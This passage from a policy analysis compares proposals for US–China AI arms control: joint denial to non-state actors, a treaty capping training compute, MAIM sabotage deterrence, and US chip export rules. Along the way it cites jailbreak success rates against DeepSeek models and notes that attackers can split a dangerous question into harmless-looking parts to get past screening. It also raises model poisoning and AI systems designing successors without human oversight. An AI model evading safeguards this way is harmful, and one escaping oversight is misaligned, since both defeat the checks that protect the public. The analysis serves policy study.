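The narrower proposals would not change the chip controls. Chan's proposed emergency line between the two governments, for example, would help officials find out quickly who was responsible if a criminal group disguised an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants who replied to him, describes an aim close to joint denial, in which the two countries would leave each other's AI development alone and restrict non-state groups' access to the most dangerous capabilities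 and the inputs needed for them. He opposes a broad embargo on technology, and he doubts that two governments would be enough to control a technology so cheap and easy to copy.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two countries to share ways of testing models and blocking misuse. They start from DeepSeek's weaker safeguards. According to US government research, DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepts malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common methods for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones.

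The two sides could discuss how to run a test without revealing its contents. For example, experts could agree on how to measure whether an AI model helps people with little training make a dangerous substance, using a harmless substitute. They would not exchange the prompts that got the model to help, or the biology that makes the real substance dangerous. Knight and Singer would also have the two sides share the design of filters and usage limits that work outside the model, but not of any safeguard that requires access to its inner workings.

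Even safety advice can strengthen a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recalls that American officials decided against giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons because they feared that greater confidence in its control would lead Pakistan to keep the weapons at higher readiness. Making AI more reliable could likewise encourage China to use it in riskier military roles. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

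These proposals would do more against criminals than against hostile states. A government that obtained a model's weights could remove the filters, and joint testing would not stop it from training its own model. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper sees a shared interest in overseeing frontier open-weight models, and such oversight would address part of the problem. But the proposals are the easiest to start. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

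### A cap on both powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, by contrast, expect AI companies to build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Such a system could kill everyone, whether an American company, the Chinese government or a terrorist group built it. Keeping AI from third parties would therefore not be enough. Washington and Beijing would also have to stop building such systems themselves, possibly for decades.

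Scher and colleagues also estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they estimate that another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

Their draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

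Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and many were already downloadable. Governments could not get those back, but Scher and colleagues think they could prevent anyone from improving the models much.

To enforce the limits, each member would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their lists every 90 days and get approval before transferring any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

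The 16-chip limit is based on how long a hidden cluster would take to train a model. Sixteen H100s running at half speed, with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over seven days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore do a small run in secret, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

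Limits on computing power would soon become less effective if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that pace, a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today. They therefore propose restricting research on better methods too, and allowing monitored runs to use only approved techniques. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but governments would still have to monitor scientists.

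Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They also acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures.

### States outside the agreement

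The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join, partly under pressure from the two powers and partly for security and access to AI infrastructure. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out. If an outside state still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger steps to disrupt the project.

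The draft goes further here than the NPT, whose members promise not to help others get the bomb. Members of the AI treaty would also have to help with reasonable measures to stop a dangerous project anywhere, or at least not obstruct them. In 1963, Khrushchev refused when Kennedy sought something similar against China's nuclear program, and a Chinese government might be just as reluctant if the project belonged to a friendly country.

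Taiwan is another difficulty, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT, and suggest a similar arrangement.

### What each side gives and gets

| | Mallaby's trade | Safety cooperation | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gives up | Possibly some chip controls; powerful open models | Some knowledge of testing and safeguards | Its lead, large training runs and some secrecy |
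| China gives up | Powerful open models | Some knowledge of testing and safeguards | Hopes of overtaking, large training runs and some secrecy |
| Other countries get | AI services without powerful open models | Safer models and perhaps technical help | Continued use of existing AI, under the same training limit |
| Inspection of the two powers | Little, if the aim is only to stop open releases | None | Permanent access to data centres |

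Mallaby's offer to other countries resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, but the NPT promised many countries something they did not have. Countries can already download Chinese models, alter them and keep them permanently. Under his deal, they would depend on services that a supplier could cut off, while the United States and China kept building stronger systems.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would treat countries more equally than the NPT does, since nobody could exceed the training limit. That would meet one of India's complaints about the treaty. Control would remain unequal, because American and Chinese inspectors could veto another country's training run, but that country could not veto theirs.

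Mallaby's plan is closer to the nuclear sequence, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to deny weapons to other countries before capping their own. He would start by limiting the spread of AI and could leave any limits on the United States and China for later. Scher and colleagues think a cap has to come early because either country could cause the disaster by itself.

### Inspecting the sponsors

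A cap would require far more intrusive inspection than the NPT, which exempted both of its sponsors. Early limits on American and Soviet missiles covered launchers that each side could count by satellite. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty as a precedent for closer inspection, with hundreds of visits in its first few years. But that treaty came 23 years after the NPT opened for signature. Its inspectors also checked weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, which satellites cannot show.

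Replying to Chan, the American contributor Michael O'Hanlon warns that computers lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes other arms control easier. How easily a data centre can be found depends on its size. Scher and colleagues say one with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Their own limit of 16 is therefore well below what they are confident anyone could detect. They would rely on sales records, police powers and informants to find the smaller installations, and each government would have to trust that the other was really searching its own territory.

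Scher and colleagues hope that chips with built-in monitoring will eventually replace some of the visits, but expect the chips to take another two to five years to develop. A higher limit on training compute would make inspection easier sooner. They calculate that a hidden cluster would need about 16,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, and intelligence services could probably find one that large. But such a limit would permit training runs a thousand times bigger than those they would allow, and it would become less effective each year unless the two governments also restricted research.

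## The case for combining mutual deterrence with denial to rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Their strategy, unlike Mallaby's, does not start with an offer to Beijing. Governments would also keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists and rogue states. To compete, countries would adopt AI in their economies and armed forces and make more chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off their supply.

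### Sabotage as a deterrent

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because they would fear for their survival whether or not the rival could control the AI. If the rival lost control, every other country would be in danger. If it kept control, it might invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten the same against American ones.

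In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose that the main trigger for deterrent action be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. People still direct that research today, even where AI does much of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that a country with a lead of only a few months could pull far ahead once AI systems were designing their own successors. People would also have little oversight of what the systems built, so even the country's allies would have reason to object.

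A rival would escalate the threatened attacks in steps, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bombing the data centres or their power supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) and attacks on the factories that supply the chips. Starting with the least severe attacks gives the other government time to notice how seriously its rival takes the matter and to negotiate.

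The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still retaliate after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM works differently because the attack comes before the danger materialises, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They therefore argue that MAIM does not depend on proving who carried out an attack, since a developer who expects sabotage will hesitate even if it could not identify the saboteur.

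But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Kennedy's officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites before China had the bomb, and even then the United States did not attack. A Chinese strike on American data centres, or an American strike on Chinese ones, would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is practical because frontier AI projects are vulnerable. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that a company would otherwise put into its models.

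Several measures are supposed to keep the threats from causing a war. Governments would tell each other which actions they would punish and how. They would build data centres far from cities to limit deaths from an attack, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals saw preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also open the data centres to some form of inspection. For example, an AI system might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreed rule.

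If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) worked, the United States and China would both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow only its opponent. MAIM would therefore have some of the same effect as the mutual cap that Scher and colleagues want to set by treaty. It would also give both countries the same reason to restrain third countries that a cap would.

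### Three ways to keep AI from rogue actors

Deterrence works only against an opponent with something to lose. A terrorist group has no data centres to sabotage and may not care about retaliation, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would instead deny it the means to attack. They propose three kinds of control, each with a precedent in efforts to contain weapons of mass destruction.

Compute security means knowing where every high-end chip is and preventing smuggling. Governments would record who owns the chips, track shipments, inspect data centres and increase penalties for violating export controls. Cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the machines around the clock. A software update could enable some chips to report their location without hardware changes. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old chips. The precedents are controls on fissile material and on the ingredients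 of chemical weapons. The chemical precedent is perhaps closer, because ordinary factories use many of those ingredients, just as ordinary companies use AI chips, so governments cannot ban them and have to monitor who buys them.

Information security protects the trained weights of the most advanced models from theft, much as governments guard weapon design secrets. AI security covers the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests or help its developer detect misuse. The precedent for these safeguards is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA refuse orders matching known pathogens. Screening requests to a model is harder because there is no complete list of dangerous questions, and an attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless.

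Hendrycks argues that AI companies should focus more on stopping terrorists and disloyal employees than on stopping superpowers. Security specialists grade AI companies on a scale that runs up to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. He thinks SL5 is very hard to reach and much less important than SL3 or SL4, which would keep out non-state groups and insiders. Stopping short of SL5 also suits MAIM, because Chinese hackers could not quietly sabotage a data centre they could not enter.

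This leaves a gap that rogue states could exploit, though the strategy is also meant to deny them access. North Korea employs skilled government hackers. A company would need defences strong enough to stop North Korea but weak enough to let China in, and it could not be sure of achieving both. If Chinese intelligence did copy an American model, the copy's security would then depend on the Chinese server that held it.

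### What the strategy asks of China

In the deterrence part of the strategy, China is both a likely saboteur and a likely target. It is a competitor in the economic part, which aims to reduce dependence on Taiwan, and closest to a partner in the denial part. The strategy concentrates on denying compute to terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks distinguishes this from denying compute to powerful countries, which he calls worth considering but does not build his case on. The strategy does not include lifting US chip controls on China, and the tougher enforcement of export controls it proposes would presumably cover them.

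Hendrycks thinks denial can begin without an agreement. His example is that the United States is safer if Russia knows where all its own fissile material is, even if Russia never tells Washington. Similarly, Americans would benefit if Beijing tracked the chips in China, and Beijing has its own reasons to do so because a terrorist could attack China too. Each country could therefore run its own system without a treaty.

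This partly answers Mallaby's claim that Beijing will not help Washington police others while Washington cuts off China's chip supply, because Beijing would be protecting itself and need not see that as a favour. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which bring China influence and commercial advantage, and for states that Washington calls rogue but Beijing does not. With two separate systems, neither government could check whether the other was letting chips or models through. Washington and Moscow wanted a written treaty in the 1960s largely because each feared that the other would arm its allies.

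### Whether the threats would work

Eight days after the strategy came out, RAND, an American research organisation, published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restated and extended it in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threat is credible at all, because hundreds of sites support AI in each country and he thinks neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

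The two camps have different targets in mind. Destroying a rival's AI industry would require striking nearly all of it, whereas MAIM only requires delaying the most advanced project, which might occupy a few enormous sites. But the developer could move its work elsewhere or spread the training over many smaller data centres. The more it did so, the more accurate Mazarr's estimate would be.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if better computer security made AI projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could no longer interfere quietly would have to choose between doing nothing and going to war.

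Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the incentive to comply. Under MAIM, a country that ignores the threat and is attacked loses the same superintelligence project it would have given up by obeying, so it may as well try to build it.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth V to the country building it, and sabotage would stop the project with probability p and cause a further loss L if it succeeded. Leaving aside the cost of building it, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pL and giving up is worth zero. If L is zero, racing is better than giving up as long as sabotage might fail. If sabotage would succeed nine times in ten, L has to be more than a ninth of V for the threat to deter. Someone who thinks superintelligence means permanent world dominance will put V very high, so L would have to be very large to deter them at those odds.

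Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its rival could direct threats at the riskiest methods so that developers chose safer ones. If the country still pressed on and refused all inspection, everyone would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. In the algebra, each step up the ladder raises L, but only by making war more likely, which is what troubles the critics.

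Another dispute concerns red lines, the thresholds that would provoke an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold in AI development and expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden advance could catch governments off guard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the strategy assumes. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft treaty, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

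Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months or years. They add that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, because a blackout is obvious when it happens. Rivals might not be able to tell from outside whether the AI systems in a data centre had started designing their own successors, or whether people were still in charge.

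Defenders of MAIM also say that critics are blaming it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. A government that believed its survival was at stake might attack even if no theory of deterrence existed. This is a fair point, but MAIM also advises governments to leave their data centres exposed, and critics can reasonably hold it responsible for the consequences of that advice.

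The most careful attempt to put odds on all this comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers the case in which America leads and China threatens, and breaks the argument into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | About 70 per cent | Some Chinese nuclear weapons would probably survive any attempt to disable them |
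| China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months | About 60 per cent | China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models |
| The United States would back down rather than risk a world war | About 60 per cent | American leaders might think China was bluffing, or move the work to protected sites |

The second and third figures assume that the earlier claims are true, so the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but even at 80 per cent for each claim, the combined chance would be only about half. Peter Wildeford, who has also written on MAIM with Delaney, lays out similar premises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

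Delaney separates the question of whether MAIM will happen from the question of whether anyone should want it. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster might accept some risk of war to stop it. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or would hate to share the future with the Chinese government, might prefer an American lead. The first person would advise building a data centre in a remote place with moderate security, so that China could sabotage it without killing many people, while the second would advise fortifying it.

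### Whether deterrence helps or hinders joint denial

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation. Governments that distrust each other will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they will not build the means to detect it without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage gives them one. A country could offer inspections in exchange for its rival's restraint, and once inspectors knew where large numbers of chips were and how they were used, that information could also help catch smugglers. Some accounts of the Cold War similarly hold that nuclear parity made Washington and Moscow more willing to cooperate against proliferation.

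Deterrence between two countries is simpler than deterrence among ten. Each new country with a frontier AI project would be another to watch and, if necessary, threaten. The United States and China would therefore have a reason to keep the number small, even if they agreed on nothing else.

A chip register that helps stop smuggling would also help an attacker find targets. This adds little risk for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, but it matters more for small or secret sites, such as a military cluster or a reserve of chips kept in case the main sites are attacked. Governments would most want to leave these sites off the register, even though inspectors would most want to check them.

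Under MAIM the exposure is partly deliberate, since each side is supposed to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires both sides to have enough visibility and ability to sabotage. But China has much less AI computing power than the United States, so if attacks destroyed the same number of chips on each side, China would lose a far larger share. Beijing might therefore reasonably refuse to reveal its sites first.

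Governments could reduce the problem by each keeping its own detailed register and exchanging only totals and reports of missing chips. This would fit Hendrycks's example of Russian fissile material. It would help Washington trace a stolen shipment without giving it the address of every Chinese data centre. But it would not prove that Beijing had reported its totals honestly, and checking them would again require access. Monitoring equipment raises a similar suspicion, because a foreign authority that receives a chip's location might also be able to shut the chip down.

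Russia creates a different conflict between deterrence and denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Good information security would remove some of that hope. American rules already restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, and a US–Chinese arrangement that treated Russia as a rogue actor would restrict it further. Joint denial might then make Russia, a nuclear power, more likely to attack the data centres that the United States and China were trying to protect. Delaney also thinks that Russia may have a stronger motive than China for sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete.

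How much mutual threats hinder cooperation therefore depends on whom the two powers want to stop. They could warn each other about a terrorist plot, or compare methods for detecting people who ask a model for help with a bioweapon, while continuing to threaten each other's data centres. This would require sharing little sensitive information. To keep compute from a hostile state, they would have to account for large numbers of chips, which would require each side to reveal the assets that the other was threatening to destroy.

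### Alternatives and American policy in 2026

Mazarr would keep the cooperation against terrorists but drop the threats to attack each other's AI programs. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country complete control. Washington and Beijing could promise not to attack each other's programs and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public to withstand AI-enabled attacks.

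Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would hide, disperse and fortify parts of the American AI system to prevent anyone from disabling it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy fortification could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hidden data centres would also make it harder for China to verify an American chip register, so Mazarr's plan suits cooperation against terrorist plots better than joint control of compute.

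Karl Mueller, another of the original RAND critics, has since co-written a similar proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. It would not try to win the race or limit its pace.

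The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, has urged policymakers to adopt the original strategy. American policy in 2026 has come to resemble parts of the strategy's plan for denial. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion article from June, President Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of AI models before release after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. His administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version, and Anthropic disabled both. The article does not credit these steps to *Superintelligence Strategy*. The ban was also much broader than a policy against rogue actors, since it covered citizens of allied countries, and the United States imposed it without China.

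On deterrence, the administration has favoured a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise against an American crash program to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, because they expect rivals to sabotage it. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, contrasts their warning with an executive order of November 2025 that compared the country's AI task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison does not show that Washington has begun such a program, but it would give a Chinese official little reason to think that America was holding back.

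## The case for keeping the American lead and denying through allies

Opponents of a bargain with Beijing argue that the United States does not need one because Washington and its allies control most of the chip supply and can keep chips from both rogue actors and China. Chris McGuire, who negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms control before moving to technology policy, made this case to Mallaby in their Council on Foreign Relations debate.

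### Why the Biden administration wanted a lead

McGuire said officials considered managing AI jointly with China but decided that a large American lead would be much safer, and they believed they could get and keep one. They also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. In his account, the Chinese government sees arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War, and as a way of keeping other countries down. Beijing also treated the United States as its main adversary and was already working against it through hacking and espionage. McGuire thought joint management would have ended with America giving away its technology.

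This was a judgement about Chinese attitudes, and McGuire did not say Beijing had turned down an offer. The judgement fits China's 1968 denunciation of the NPT as a fraud. But China joined the treaty in 1992, so its suspicion of arms control has not ruled out every agreement.

The policy also depends on how long the lead is. Mallaby objected that a lead of three to six months hardly matters if Chinese companies put AI to use faster than American ones. McGuire replied that no advantage in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expects the controls to hurt more as training takes more chips, and thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might be unable to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. He conceded that Chinese developers can stay closer by distilling American models.

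Even a long lead would not stop a terrorist from downloading an older model. McGuire responds that the best open-weight models come from China, so slowing China is the quickest way to slow their spread. He also wants an American law on open models, though he warns that free-speech rights make one hard to write. He admits he has no good answer to a small model that could run on a home computer and still do serious harm.

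### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than McGuire. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they claim that Beijing would sign an AI agreement intending to break it. American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. China, which is behind in both models and chips, would also gain time to catch up.

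Their evidence about China itself comes from trade. They say Beijing has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations. Their examples of cheating on arms control are Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and they cite no Chinese breach. The trade record is a reason to want strong verification, but it is weak support for the claim that China has already decided to cheat.

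Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) The objection is stronger against a mutual cap than against joint denial. If Beijing promised to keep chips from North Korea, Washington would look for the chips in North Korea and along the smuggling routes, and would not need to know what Chinese data centres were computing.

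Dodge and Hochberg also fear that an AI agreement would spread the technology, as Atoms for Peace did with nuclear technology. In his 1953 speech of that name, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programs. Their warning is fair for any deal that offers other countries AI in return for restraint. Mallaby's version carries less of this risk, because a customer who queries a model on someone else's servers learns much less than a country that operates its own reactor.

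Proponents of this approach want the United States to restrict chips, cloud access, software and skilled workers to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to press its allies to help. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies will last five to ten years. They also argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, because the present controls leak so badly. But their own policy would rely on many of the same customs checks and company records.

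### How Washington controls chips made abroad

The Biden administration issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

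Washington claims authority over foreign-made chips under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made with certain American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more such rules and new limits on the fast memory used in AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry.

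Washington still needs its allies to help restrict exports of chipmaking machines, some of which come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if the United States restricted chip sales to its allies, those two governments might refuse to further limit selling the machines to China or servicing those already there. Washington could try to force them with the foreign direct product rule, but Carnegie thinks using it widely would be risky.

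### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which put the world's countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. Each country in the large middle group could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington.

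Trusted American cloud companies could exceed these limits, but they had to keep most of their AI chips in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also controlled the weights of models trained on the largest clusters, and companies could not store those weights in embargoed countries.

This was an AI non-proliferation scheme run by one power. Like the NPT, it gave countries unequal rights, and the governments left out of the top group complained, including India and Israel. Those two were in the middle group, along with Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Carnegie recommended a larger top group and a clear way for countries to join it.

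The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Carnegie expected the administration to place controls on smuggling centres in Southeast Asia instead, and warned that smugglers would move elsewhere, as they had after the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

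The administration also changed its mind about sales to China itself. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within the Biden limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

A January 2026 rule set the terms for shipping H200 chips to China, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. BIS would consider each application separately. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and those imported for testing faced a 25 per cent tariff.

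By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

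Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

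McGuire calls this policy incoherent because the administration's own AI plan says the United States must keep AI compute from its adversaries. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, explains the softer line as a response to Beijing's controls on rare earths, minerals that American industry needs. If he is right, Beijing can retaliate when Washington uses its control over chips, a weakness of denial without China that its supporters tend to overlook.

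The administration defended controlled sales as a way to strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia had argued that staying out of China would help its Chinese competitors. Bresnick answers that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, and has already told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. China's armed forces are seeking American chips, and DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in their purchasing documents. Bresnick accepts that smuggling will continue and treats the controls as a way to give the US military more time.

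### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security next tightened controls on 16 November with a rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold to companies from China or another embargoed country have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

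The rule does not ban these rentals outright. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also does not apply to rentals below a threshold of about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit, 750 H100s could do the computation behind DeepSeek-V3 in about six and a half weeks.

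For the five countries that now need licences for the chips themselves, the rule exempts purchases by American companies that file reports. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless all the companies involved are preapproved, and that chip designers in Israel face new obstacles. Denial through allies therefore involves considerable pressure on friendly countries.

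The rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. That leaves a gap in nonproliferation controls, because a hostile state that obtained a frontier model's weights would not need to train its own.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals of computing power. It previously advised that export law did not cover them, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules prohibited these rentals all along, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. The details of its interim final rule could still change, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison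 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What the nuclear locks show

The United States can keep its lead and still talk to China. McGuire's example is the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop a thief or a disloyal officer from using such a weapon.

It is less clear how much Washington gave Moscow. RAND says the United States shared the technology, while McGuire mentions only "some quiet cooperation". Neither specifies whether American officials handed over designs or just explained how such locks worked. The difference matters for AI because explaining why a safeguard is useful gives away much less than showing a rival how to build it.

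According to RAND, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make their cooperation possible, and a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends that American AI experts get to know their Chinese counterparts now, but keep mostly to non-technical subjects such as how to report accidents. Technical work is riskier because, for instance, a test that measures how well a model can hack could also help a developer train it to hack better.

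The locks are a good precedent for safety talks but a poor one for joint denial, because they protected the two powers' own weapons. The NPT is a better precedent for McGuire's argument, because Moscow signed it without getting American weapons technology.

### Whether chip controls cost Washington China's help

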